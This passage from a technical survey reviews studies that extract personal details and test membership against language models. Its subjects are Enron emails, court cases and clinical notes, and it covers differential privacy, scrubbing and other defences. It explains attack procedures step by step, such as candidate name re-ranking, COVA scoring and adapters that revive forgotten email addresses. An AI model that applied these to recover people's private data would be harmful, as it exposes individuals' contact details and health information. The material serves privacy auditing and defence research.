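Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out how hard a secret must be to guess before differential privacy protects it from extraction. In their game, the attacker knows the text before the secret, may query the model freely and then submits a list of $m$ guesses. Let $\kappa$ be the best chance of success with $m$ guesses and no access to the model. For a guarantee with $\delta=0$, the attacker's chance of success with the model is at most

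$$\min\left(e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)\right)$$

They show that this bound is exact for many values of $\kappa$, in the sense that some private training method reaches it. They also turn it into a rule about the secret's min-entropy $H_\infty$, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of its most likely value. To keep the chance of extraction at or below a level $\tau$ of up to one half, it is enough that

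$$H_\infty\ge\varepsilon\log_2 e+\log_2\frac{m}{\tau}$$

If $\varepsilon=5$ and an organisation accepts a 1% chance of extraction with one guess, the secret needs at least 7.2 + 6.6 ≈ 13.9 bits. A random four-digit code has 13.3 bits, which is slightly too few, while a random seven-digit phone number has 23.3 bits, which is enough.

Repetition weakens this protection quickly. With $k$ copies of the secret, $k\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$, so a secret with 50 copies would need about 367 bits, far more than any phone number has. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why the Noor attack extracted nothing at 50 copies. The noise protected those secrets in practice, but a stronger attack might still succeed. Che and colleagues found a similar gap between guarantee and practice when they fine-tuned Pythia 410M with privacy budgets up to 16 and extracted no canaries with up to eight copies.

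The rule also narrows the counterexamples of Liu and colleagues. If a model has such a guarantee and an attacker can still extract a text with high probability, the text must have been fairly easy to guess beforehand. This matters when auditors choose canaries, because extracting an easily guessed canary does not show that the model memorized it. At $\varepsilon=4$, Che and colleagues could reproduce 32.1% of the canaries below their entropy threshold by guessing alone, and none of the 39 above it.

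Che and colleagues also prove that when an auditor uses only loss-based scores, memorization and extraction can each occur without the other. They define memorization as the average change in a model's score on a record when that record replaces another in the training set. Suppose training narrows each of a secret's four tokens to four equally likely candidates. The loss on the true secret falls sharply, so a membership test detects it. But 4⁴ = 256 completions remain equally likely, so 16 guesses have only a 6.25% chance of including the right one.

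In one experiment, Pythia 410M was trained on data with a deliberately designed structure. A loss test separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, but 16 guesses found the secret in only one of 16 trials. Nobody has shown that ordinary training data produces the same pattern.

A model can also reveal a secret in response to an unrelated prompt while giving the original record the same probabilities as a model that never saw it. This is more worrying for an auditor than the opposite case, because every loss-based test on the record would miss the leak. Causing such a leak requires control over how the model is trained or served, so it mainly concerns organisations that don't trust their model supplier.

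### Exposed records behind a weak average

Averages can hide extractable secrets even when no one has tampered with the model. Maricato tested pretrained Pythia models on a fair split of the Pile. A classifier that used only the words in each document, without querying the model, had an AUC of 0.646. Adding a measure of how well the model's outputs matched the rest of the document raised the AUC by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024. By this measure, 32 samples per document gave no clear evidence of membership.

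Yet the same sampling method produced the 83 exact email addresses and phone numbers described earlier, from 500 other Pile documents. Pythia 6.9B reproduced 21.3% of the email addresses but only 9.5% of the phone numbers. It reproduced the address or number in 35.8% of cases where the preceding text was code or markup, compared with 12.1% for ordinary prose. Across all 500 documents, the share reproduced rose from 5.6% for the model with 410 million parameters to 16.6% for the one with 6.9 billion.

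Maricato also compared two versions of Pythia 2.8B, one trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The leak rates were 12.8% for the ordinary version and 14.0% for the deduplicated one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The deduplicated version was trained on about one and a half passes through its smaller dataset, which may have offset some of the benefit of removing duplicates.

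Removing duplicate documents may also leave many copies of an address in place, because the same address can appear in documents that otherwise differ. The planted secrets in the Noor experiment were exact copies of whole examples, which deduplication would remove. To find out how often its fine-tuning data repeats a phone number, an organisation has to count that number's occurrences across all records.

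## Real records: personal information from email and court cases

Experiments with planted secrets show how repetition affects leakage, but the researcher chooses the format of each secret and the text around it. In real correspondence, a person's name appears in greetings, signatures and quoted replies, with different text around it each time. Few collections of real correspondence are public, so most tests of leakage from such text use the same ones.

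### The Enron emails and the court cases

The Enron corpus contains about 600,000 emails from 158 employees of Enron, an American energy company. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made them public during its 2002 investigation. A typical email opens with a greeting and closes with a signature, which may include the sender's email address, work address, phone number and homepage.

The ECHR corpus contains about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case is a numbered list of facts that describes the people involved and often gives their full names.

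Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, used both corpora, along with Yelp reviews of dentists, psychologists and other health services. They counted people's names with a tagger, a program that marks names, places, dates and other identifiers in text:

| Corpus | Records | Tokens per record | Distinct names | Records with a name | Appearances per name |
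|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases (one fact per record) | 118,161 | 88 | 16,133 | 24% | 4.7 |
| Enron emails | over 120,000 | 346 | 105,880 | 81% | 11.7 |
| Yelp health reviews | 78,794 | 144 | 17,035 | 55% | about 5 |

The values behind the averages in the last column vary widely. In the court cases, at least 90% of the names appear fewer than three times.

### Three attacks on fine-tuned GPT-2

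Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each corpus until its validation perplexity stopped improving. Their attacker sees the probability of every possible next token but not the model's weights. They designed three attacks that differ in what the attacker already knows. Later researchers have reused the attacks and the defence tests.

In the extraction attack, the attacker knows nothing about the records. The researchers gave the model an empty prompt 15,000 times, collected about 4 million tokens and tagged the names in them. They discarded every name that also appeared in 13 million tokens generated by the public GPT-2. For the court cases, the remaining names included 23% of the names in the training data.

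About 30% of the names the model generated were real names from the training data. After 500,000 tokens the figure was 50%, so an attacker who stops early gets fewer names, but a larger share of them are real. A name that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, and some names that occurred only once leaked too.

In the reconstruction attack, the attacker has a redacted document and wants to know whose name is missing. The attack works as follows.

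1. Fill any other gaps in the sentence with a public model built for that purpose.
2. Let the target model continue the text before the missing name many times, and collect 64 candidate names.
3. Put each candidate into the gap and keep the one that makes the whole sentence most probable.

An older attack used only the text before the gap and took the model's most probable continuation. A newer attack also used the text after the gap, which raised the success rate from 5.8% to 18.3% on the court cases and from 1.8% to 12.7% on Enron. Enron emails usually name the recipient in the first line, so the older attack had almost no text to use. When the right name was among the candidates for an Enron email, the newer attack picked it about 70% of the time, so most of its failures occurred because the right name wasn't on the candidate list.

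In the inference attack, the attacker has the redacted document and a list of people that includes the person whose name was removed. For example, a journalist might have a redacted judgment and the names of everyone who sued a government that year. With 100 names on the list, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on the court cases and 51% on the Enron emails, compared with about 1% for random guessing. With 500 names, it succeeded 51% of the time on the court cases and 34% on the emails.

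These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The figure after each arrow is for a model trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=8$:

| Measure | Court cases | Enron | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of training names found | 23.0% → 3.0% | 7.2% → 2.3% | 13.6% → 6.5% |
| Extraction: share of generated names that were real | 29.6% → 2.9% | 35.4% → 11.6% | 14.3% → 7.7% |
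| Reconstruction: right name found | 18.3% → 0.6% | 12.7% → 0.6% | 1.7% → 0.4% |
| Inference: right name chosen from 100 | 70.1% → 8.3% | 50.5% → 3.8% | 28.3% → 4.3% |

An attacker can recover 18% of the missing names from the court-case model without a list of candidate names, and 70% with one. A leakage rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the attacker knew.

### What differential privacy and scrubbing removed

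Differential privacy lowered every figure in the table, and the models trained with it leaked no name that occurred only once. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon=8$ is too loose to explain this protection, especially on Enron, where the average name appears almost twelve times.

The protected Enron model never produced a real phone number, but it did produce real email addresses, which were about as long as the phone numbers. Lukas and colleagues point out that an email address is usually based on its owner's name.

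Lukas and colleagues also tested scrubbing, which replaces every identifier that the tagger finds with a mask before training. On the court cases, extraction and reconstruction found nothing after scrubbing, and the inference attack did no better than guessing. But extraction and reconstruction found nothing partly because of how they were tested. The same tagger scrubbed the training data and searched the output, so if it missed a name in the training data, it could easily miss the same name in the output. They cite tests in which such taggers found between 77% and 93% of identifiers.

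Scrubbing also left the rest of each sentence in the training data. A membership attack that used models trained on similar cases had an AUC of 0.96 against the unprotected model and 0.82 against the scrubbed one. It was no better than chance against the model trained with differential privacy.

Both defences made the model worse at predicting court cases. Perplexity on unseen text was 9 without a defence, 14 with differential privacy and 16 with scrubbing. Much of the increase from scrubbing comes from the missing names, since masking the names in the unprotected model's output raised its perplexity to 14.

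### GPT-3 fine-tuned through OpenAI's API

In *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*, Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) tried similar attacks on a commercial service. They fine-tuned Curie, a version of GPT-3, on Enron emails. OpenAI did not disclose how its service trained the model, so the researchers could observe only the model's output.

The researchers first trained the model to sort emails into seven folders. Every training email ended with a marker, after which the model had to give the folder's name. When they left the marker out, the model wrote ordinary text instead. They queried it 1,800 times, half with an empty prompt and half with random web snippets, and queried the base model just as often.

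The fine-tuned model produced 257 items from the training emails that the base model did not, about 4% of the identifiers in those emails. Only 51 were names of people. The others were organisations (92), numbers such as dates (55), places (28), sums of money (28) and buildings (3). About one in 40 of the items the model generated was real, so an attacker without the training data would struggle to pick out the real ones.

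In a second test, the model learned from just 149 emails to write an email from its subject line. It produced 236 (28%) of the identifiers in those emails when prompted with their subject lines, and 223 (26%) when prompted with 255 subject lines that were not in the training set. Someone drafting a new email with a product built on such a model could therefore see details from a colleague's old one.

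This second result is weaker evidence of memorization than it appears. Sun and colleagues did not remove items that the base model also produces, because more of the output looked specific to Enron. A well-known company or city would therefore count as a leak even if GPT-3 had guessed it. They also ran 1,275 queries with the unseen subject lines and only 745 with the others.

The study shows that OpenAI's service did not prevent one model, now old, from memorizing one public dataset. A customer can't use this result to estimate how much another model or service would leak.

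### Guessable addresses and contaminated base models

Enron email addresses usually have the form firstname.lastname@enron.com. A model that learns this pattern from some employees' emails can write the address of an employee who does not appear in its training data.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, measured how much predictable address formats inflate success at extracting email addresses. They tested GPT-Neo, an open model, without fine-tuning. They dropped Enron's own addresses as too easy and kept 3,238 from other domains. When the prompt contained the person's name and five examples from the same domain, the largest model got 37% of the addresses right. A simple rule based on common address formats got 47%. Of the model's 1,200 correct answers, only 17 did not fit a standard format.

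The best prompt that used only a person's name, without the email domain, imitated the header of a forwarded email and recovered 1.24% of the addresses. The same prompt recovered 0.19% of a comparison set of addresses that were not in the training data. Most of the few correct answers therefore depended on the training data.

The Pile, the dataset used to pretrain GPT-Neo and the Pythia models, includes the Enron email corpus. When Huang and colleagues gave the largest GPT-Neo model the 200 tokens before each email address, it reproduced 8.8% of the addresses. If a researcher fine-tunes a GPT-Neo or Pythia model on Enron and then extracts an address, the model may have already learned it during pretraining.

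*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examines reported leaks in 32 languages and attributes most of them to clues in the prompt, such as a name that reappears in the address, rather than to memorization. It proposes testing for memorization only with prompts that give few such clues. This rule is sensible for identifying memorization but less useful for measuring harm, because revealing a person's correct address exposes them even if the model partly guessed it.

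### Fine-tuning can revive older information

*The Janus Interface* (2023) reports that fine-tuning can recover personal details that a model learned earlier and seemed to have forgotten. This fine-tuning attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 7B. Running an extraction attack before and after fine-tuning and subtracting the results may therefore not fully correct for contamination, because details that appear only after fine-tuning could still come from the base model's earlier training.

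The Janus attack needs some real private records to train on, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, found a way to do without them. They trained six models on 3,000 pairs of names and Enron email addresses, then continued training on Wikipedia text, which made the models worse at recalling the addresses. After this, GPT-2 Medium could give 42 of 100 target addresses.

The attacker then asks the model for people's addresses, keeps the 50 answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not they are correct, and trains a LoRA adapter on them. With this adapter, GPT-2 Medium produced 63 of the 100 addresses. Across the six models, the adapter increased the number of addresses produced by 6 to 21.

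To check where the gain came from, Li and colleagues attached the same adapter to a matching model that had never trained on the 100 targets. That model gave 13 addresses with or without the adapter, so the gain depended on the earlier training on those addresses, not just the adapter. The gain also held, at 57 addresses, when the attacker asked only about people who appeared in neither the original training pairs nor the test.

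The unexposed model got 13 addresses right, which shows how guessable the addresses were. Li and colleagues made the names by splitting each address at its dots, hyphens and underscores. When they used random strings as addresses instead, the attack recovered far less. It also recovered almost nothing after they applied an unlearning method to the target addresses. Because they taught the model the addresses in a separate training stage, the experiment does not show how much Enron material from ordinary pretraining could be recovered.

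Subtracting the base model's result can overstate how much the fine-tuning data leaked. Suppose an auditor treated the model that gave 42 addresses as the base model and the one that gave 63 as the fine-tuned model. The auditor would report 21 new leaks, although the fine-tuning data contained no genuine private records.

The GPT-2 experiments could also have counted some names that the model learned in pretraining, because Lukas and colleagues removed only the names that it produced before fine-tuning. Their results with differential privacy suggest that the effect was small. Models trained this way also learned the general style of court cases, which should have been enough to bring out names from pretraining, yet they produced only 3% of the names, compared with 23% without differential privacy.

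### Controls that separate new leakage from old

Several controls are available, and each one deals with a different part of the problem:

| Control | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the attack on the base model | Details that the base model already gives | Revived details, and formats learned in fine-tuning |
| Run it on held-out records from the same source | Revived details and learned formats | Real leaks about people who appear in both sets, which it may count as guesses |
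| Use invented personal details | Anything from pretraining | Guessable formats |
| Compare with a simple guessing rule | Formats that the rule covers | Revived details |
| Train a matching model without the target records | All of these, if nothing else differs | Little, but it needs a second training run |

The held-out records should come from a random split of the corpus, so that they are as likely as the training records to be in the pretraining data.

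### Invented people in medical and legal conversations

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided contamination by inventing the personal details. They started from real medical and legal questions on Reddit and assigned each to an invented person. A language model then extended the conversations with tasks that need personal details, such as writing an email to the user's doctor that includes a date of birth and phone number. Each person appeared in two or three conversations on average.

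They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on this data and kept the checkpoint that performed best on validation data, which came after five epochs. The attacker knows a person's name, and sometimes other details, and wants that person's city, email address or date of birth. The attacker can see token probabilities but does not have the base model.

Their attack, COVA, first searches for many complete answers instead of committing early to the most probable opening tokens. This matters for a date such as 12/31, whose first digits may look less likely than those of 12/11 until the last one is in place. For cities and dates, the attack then re-ranks the best answers. If $C$ is a candidate, $P_t$ is a prompt such as "The city of residence of Jane Doe is" and $P_g$ is the same prompt without the name, the score is

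$$s(C)=\log p(C\mid P_t)-\log p(C\mid P_g)$$

This lowers the rank of large cities that the model would suggest for anyone. It resembles calibration, but uses the target model with a generic prompt in place of a reference model.

These are the shares of details that appeared among the attack's top 50 answers for the medical data, before and after fine-tuning:

| Detail | Attacker knows only the name | Attacker has the redacted conversation |
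|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% → 15.7% | 8.0% → 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% → 15.9% | 9.0% → 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 2.6% |

The people did not exist, so the base model's correct answers can only be guesses. Many of the email addresses contain part of the owner's name, which explains some of the correct guesses. Furukawa and Oprea also left out New York and Los Angeles, which the base model suggested for almost everyone. People in the legal data lived in fewer places, so their cities were easier to guess. An attacker with a short summary of the dispute found the right city 35.9% of the time, only 4.4 percentage points more than with the base model.

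Allowing fifty answers is generous to the attacker. With five answers, an attacker who knew only the name found 4.6% of the email addresses in the medical data, compared with 2.5% before fine-tuning. An attacker with only the name did no better than chance on dates of birth, since 50 random guesses across 60 years of possible birthdays would also succeed about 0.2% of the time.

Given the name alone, COVA's search found 15.9% of the email addresses and ordinary sampling found 4.0%, so an auditor who relied on sampling would have missed most of the leakage.

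Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning changed the share of email addresses in the top five by −0.6 percentage points for the model with 3 billion parameters, +4.8 for 7 billion and +13.8 for 14 billion. The number of conversations per person had no consistent effect, unlike in the GPT-2 experiments and the tests with planted email addresses. But no detail appeared more than ten times here, and the attacker had to match each detail to the right person.

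Furukawa and Oprea also attacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after fine-tuning it for five epochs. Its API returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so they left out the re-ranking. When the attack used only the name, the share of email addresses in the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 13.2%, and the share of cities from 2.9% to 8.1%. This is better evidence about commercial fine-tuning than the GPT-3 test, because Gemini cannot have learned these details in pretraining.

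The scrubbing trial measured the defence's accuracy and its effect on the models' usefulness, but not how much the models leaked after training on scrubbed data. The tagger, Microsoft's Presidio, masked every email address but missed 38% of locations. It also masked medication doses as dates. After training on the scrubbed data, the medical model put masks into its replies and gave a usable answer to only 64% of the tasks that needed personal details. The legal model gave usable answers to 85% of such tasks.

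### Filling in redacted emails with diffusion models

The reconstruction attack on GPT-2 needs a candidate list because GPT-2 generates text from left to right, whereas diffusion language models can fill a gap directly. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fully fine-tuned LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B on 10,000 Enron emails for five epochs. They then gave each model 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and had it fill in the rest.

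The position of the revealed tokens mattered. These are the shares of hidden email addresses and phone numbers that LLaDA recovered, with the result for unseen Enron emails in brackets:

| Tokens revealed | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 1.95% (0.12%) | 1.75% (0.05%) |
| Last 50 | 2.20% (0%) | 1.43% (0.09%) |
| 25 at each end | 6.33% (0.11%) | 4.56% (0.05%) |
| Middle 50 | 2.71% (0.05%) | 4.56% (0.16%) |

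The figures in brackets are the control, measured on emails held out of fine-tuning. These emails leaked far less, so nearly all of this leakage came from the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning had only helped the model recall emails from pretraining or taught it Enron's address format, the held-out emails should have leaked at a similar rate.

Wang and Asokan then tested an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training emails, for example because a court ordered their release. The attacker gives the model the full passage with only the identifier missing. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of email addresses and 28.9% of phone numbers, compared with 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning. Dream recovered 10.8% of email addresses and 35.8% of phone numbers.

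They compared the results of this stronger attack only with the base model's and did not repeat the attack on unseen emails. Some of the 40.5% may therefore be addresses that the fine-tuned model built from a name elsewhere in the email and the format it had learned. The phone numbers are better evidence of memorization, since nobody can work out a phone number from a name.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, which writes from left to right, on the same emails. Given all the text before the missing address, Llama-2 recovered 35.9%, while the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream recovered 16.3% and 2.9%. Given the text on both sides, LLaDA recovered 40.5%, more than Llama-2 did with this prefix attack, so an auditor who ran only the prefix attack would overestimate how much safer diffusion models are. Llama-2 was still the most exposed of the three, because the candidate-ranking attack from the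 GPT-2 experiments raised its recovery rate to 49.9%.

LoRA did not reliably reduce leakage in these tests. With 25 tokens revealed at each end, the recovery rate for email addresses on LLaDA was 6.3% after full fine-tuning and 4.6% with LoRA, but on Dream it was higher with LoRA, at 2.7% compared with 0.9%. The LoRA runs used a learning rate four times that of full fine-tuning, which may have offset some of LoRA's usual protection. Dream's results after full fine-tuning also varied widely between runs.

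Organisations often follow training on their own records with general instruction tuning, and Wang and Asokan tested whether the second stage erases what the model memorised from those records. After they trained the Enron version of LLaDA on 10,000 general instructions, it recovered fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before.

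## Real records: clinical text

Clinical notes contain a lot of repeated text. Doctors often copy parts of an old note into a new one, and templates put the same sentences into thousands of patients' records. Copying means that a model trains on the same patient's details more than once per epoch. Templates lead to word-for-word matches that reveal nothing about anyone, so an audit of a clinical model has to distinguish template text from copied patient details.

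### Early audits of BERT and GPT-2

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, trained BERT, a smaller version of BERT, and GPT-2 on hospital notes for four epochs. BERT, an early Google model, learns to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text, while GPT-2 predicts the next word. One source was MIMIC-III, a research database with notes on about 46,000 critical-care patients in the US. They kept the notes of 30% of the patients out of training.

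Their simplest attack flagged a text as a member if its loss was below the average loss on the training data. The strongest attack, which needed the model's weights, fed the size of the gradient in each layer to a classifier trained on known members and non-members. They reported leakage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Leakage was highest for GPT-2 under the gradient attack, at about 7 percentage points, while smaller models leaked about 2. An attacker with a 7-point advantage would guess right 53.5% of the time in the coin-flip game.

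Leakage was higher when the attacker averaged the loss over all of a patient's notes. It also tended to be higher for patients with rare combinations of diagnoses.

Jagannatha and colleagues also tried DP-SGD. With a privacy budget of about 0.6, BERT's loss on unseen notes after one epoch was 5.65, worse than the 3.49 it had before any training on notes. With a hundredth of the noise, the loss fell to 2.00 and the measured leakage was still only about 1 point. But the formal guarantee was meaningless at that setting, since the privacy budget was already above 400 with ten times as much noise. After further training on MedNLI, a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, all the BERT models trained with DP-SGD, including those with high loss on notes, did better than ordinary BERT and came close to the one trained on notes without DP-SGD.

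Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, suspected that earlier audits had found little because their attacks were weak. They attacked ClinicalBERT, a BERT model that another group had trained on MIMIC-III. BERT doesn't give a probability for a whole text, so they hid 15% of the tokens at random, measured the loss on those tokens, and averaged over ten random choices. They then subtracted the same measure under PubMed-BERT, a model trained on medical papers. These are the results for passages of 20 to 60 tokens:

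| Measure | Plain loss | Calibrated with PubMed-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, single passages | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| Members found at 10% FPR | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| Members found at 1% FPR | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| AUC, all of a patient's passages together | 0.915 | 0.992 |

The attack still reached an AUC of 0.883 when the reference model was ordinary BERT rather than a medical model. The patient-level figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 99 members and 89 non-members.

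The stronger attack explains only part of the difference from the earlier audit. Mireshghallah and colleagues also ran the simple test with the average training loss as its threshold. Their reported precision and recall imply a leakage of about 21 points by the earlier audit's measure, three times the highest figure that Jagannatha and colleagues found with any attack. ClinicalBERT was therefore probably leakier to begin with, perhaps because it was trained for longer. Calibration raised the measured leakage to about 69 points.

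They also attacked a version of ClinicalBERT whose training text had the patient's name in front of every passage. The calibrated AUC rose to 0.960, while the plain-loss AUC fell to 0.561. The comparison was unfair because the non-member passages had no names in front. The model had learned to predict a name there, so an unseen patient's passage with a name added might have scored just as high.

### Membership tests on newer medical models

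Llemr is an open model that answers questions about a patient's medical history, which it receives as a sequence of events such as lab tests and prescriptions. The work-in-progress paper *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data. Both sets came from de-identified hospital records.

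The plain loss test had an AUC of 0.539 and found 1.5% of members at a 1% FPR. The best version of Min-K%++ reached an AUC of 0.549. Rewording the questions and answers with ChatGPT before testing made almost no difference (AUC 0.540). This could mean that the model remembers the content rather than the exact words, or that members and non-members differ slightly in subject, which would help any test. The researchers did not check for such a difference with a classifier that doesn't use the model.

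They didn't try a reference model either. The average loss was 1.96 on members and 2.22 on non-members, a sizeable gap for an AUC so close to 0.5. The loss must therefore vary a lot from one answer to the next, so calibrating it with a reference model might reveal more leakage in Llemr. Calibration doesn't always help on medical text, however. At a 1% FPR, it found fewer members than the plain loss did in all three models that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on doctors' answers.

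Calibration worked well in a study of LoRA. In the thesis *AI Safety*, Savine (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for three epochs on about 3,000 sentences about drug side effects. The sentences came from published medical literature rather than hospital files, so the base model may have already seen some of them.

Savine compared the four matrices in each attention layer. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the value and output matrices determine what information that token contributes. At rank 1, training only the value matrices gave an AUC of 0.80 and training only the output matrices gave 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the query or key matrices alone. When Savine trained all four at increasing ranks, the AUC stopped rising at about rank 50.

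The thesis doesn't measure how well each version learned the task. Hu and colleagues, who proposed LoRA, found that the value and output matrices also gave better results on one of their two tasks, so these matrices may leak more because they learn more.

### Names that appear only in the input

Many clinical models read a whole letter but write only a short text that needs no names. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether such models still memorize the names they read. They used two sets of German records from a university hospital in Munich:

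- 2,553 pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours. The model learned to extract five facts, such as whether the tumour was malignant.
- 26,306 discharge summaries from 1996 to 2014. The model learned to write the follow-up plan. The researchers masked any names in the plans, so names appeared only in the input.

They mainly fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at low precision. They used a rank of 8 and trained for 10 to 25 epochs with early stopping.

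In their prefix attack, the model received the 50 tokens before a name and continued with greedy decoding. An easier version of the attack also gave away the first letter of the name. They counted how often the output contained the right name, allowing for small spelling differences, and separately how often it contained any name from the dataset. These are the counts for the discharge summaries, before and after fine-tuning:

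| Model | Right name | Right name, given its first letter | Any name in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 | 1,940 → 1,604 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 | 945 → 4,803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 | 1,781 → 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 | 1,406 → 1,539 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 | 1,234 → 499 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 | 1,183 → 1,437 |
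| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 | 3,272 → 9,185 |

The hospital had never released these records, so the base models' correct answers must have been guesses or names copied from the prompt. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct names in only two of the seven models. When the first letter was given, it raised the number in the four smallest models and lowered it in the other three. Even the largest increase, from 25 to 91, is doubtful, because Szep and colleagues repeated that training run with four other random seeds and got 29 to 36. Each of the five runs recovered 12 to 15 different names, and the base model recovered 15.

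Matches to any name rose in five models, sometimes by a lot, but they are weak evidence of memorization. A fine-tuned model may have learned that a German surname usually follows "Dr.", and common surnames will often match someone named in the 26,306 letters. An attack on held-out summaries would distinguish this learned pattern from memorization, but the researchers did not run one.

When told to recover text from its training data, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced 46,186 matches to names in the dataset, far more than with the ordinary prefix. The paper concludes that the prefix attack underestimates memorization. But the base model produced 45,637 matches with the same prompt, so nearly all of these matches must have an explanation other than fine-tuning. Both models may have repeated names that were already in the prompt.

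On the pathology reports, neither model gave the right name under greedy decoding, and matches to any name rose only from 6 to 11. The study also tested synthetic financial documents in seven languages, where the number of right names rose from 3,402 to 3,601 while the number of distinct names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. Many of those names were as easy to guess as "John Doe".

Fine-tuning can even reduce the number of personal details a model gets right. Of about 231,000 personal details of all types in the discharge summaries, the 1B model got 2,148 right before fine-tuning and 1,378 afterwards. Most of the drop was in postcodes, where the number correct fell from 775 to 30.

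### Why a name's frequency predicted so little

In the planted-secret experiments, the number of copies largely determined whether a model reproduced a secret. Szep and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for names in the discharge summaries, where a name's frequency explained 23.7% of the variance in how often it appeared in the model's output. The model produced some of the most frequent names, those in the letterheads, only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

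These results can both be right because the models learned to produce different text. In the planted-secret experiments, the model was trained to produce the secret itself, so every copy raised the secret's probability. The hospital model learned to write follow-up plans without names. If its loss covered only the plan, as the researchers' description implies, no training step directly taught it to produce a name, and repeating a name a hundred times would have changed little.

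One of their failed defences fits this explanation. It alternated ordinary training with extra steps, run on a sample of the names, that were meant to discourage memorization. The resulting model produced the right name 2,006 times without being given the first letter, compared with once after ordinary fine-tuning. All 2,006 matches came from 17 names, an average of 118 each, so these names recur throughout the letters. Repetition seems to have mattered a great deal once training involved the names directly, although this was a single run.

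The 23.7% figure is also less informative than it looks, because it comes from one run and counts any appearance of the name in the output as a match, including guesses. The fitted line implies an average of more than 1.1 matches per name. But that run produced 6,995 matches in total, and the dataset contains over 18,000 different names, so the average over all names would be below 0.4. The graph must therefore leave out names that never appeared in the output, and it cannot show whether frequent names were more likely to appear at all.

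Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 did not increase the total number of correct names. With the first letter given, the total was 40 at both ranks under greedy decoding and 849 at both ranks with 32 random samples per prefix. The number of distinct names rose from 17 to 23 under greedy decoding and from 165 to 199 with random sampling. Identical totals on both measures would be a remarkable coincidence, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

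### Defences for the discharge summaries

Szep and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with three other defences. One was differential privacy with a budget of 6. Another was UnDial, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of chosen names after fine-tuning. The last was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a version of a text with masked details over the original. These are averages for Llama 3.2 1B over five runs, or three for differential privacy. The task score measures how close the generated plan is in meaning to the real one:

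| Training | Task score | Right name, given its first letter | Any name in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.523 | 25 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 | 1,562 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27 | 327 |
| UnDial | 0.700 | 29 | 1,631 |
| DPO | 0.721 | 31 | 1,343 |

The researchers report that the best defence reduced direct memorization by about 40%, from an average of 46 matches to 27. Much of this reduction depends on one ordinary fine-tuning run with 91 matches. Without that run, the average for ordinary fine-tuning is 34, and an untrained model already has 25. This leaves very little leakage for any defence to remove, so the experiment can't show which one works best.

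Differential privacy brought matches to any name well below the base model's level. Some of this drop may come from worse text, because the models trained with differential privacy occasionally repeated themselves when attacked.

DPO had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Matches to any name fell from 5,469 to 18, and correct names with the first letter given fell from 48 to 3, but the task score also dropped from 0.739 to 0.701. DPO teaches a model to write masks instead of names, so these counts measure only the model's output, and its weights may still contain the names. A membership test would have been a useful check on this.

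### What the attacker knows about the patient

An attacker who wants to learn about a particular patient probably won't have the exact text that precedes a secret. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model reveals to people with different prior knowledge, from an acquaintance to someone with part of a leaked note.

Qwen3.5 9B was trained for three epochs on 378,035 notes, with names included, from 26,948 patients at 192 US family practices. This was continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict every token of the notes and isn't taught a particular task. All the patients had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV or depression.

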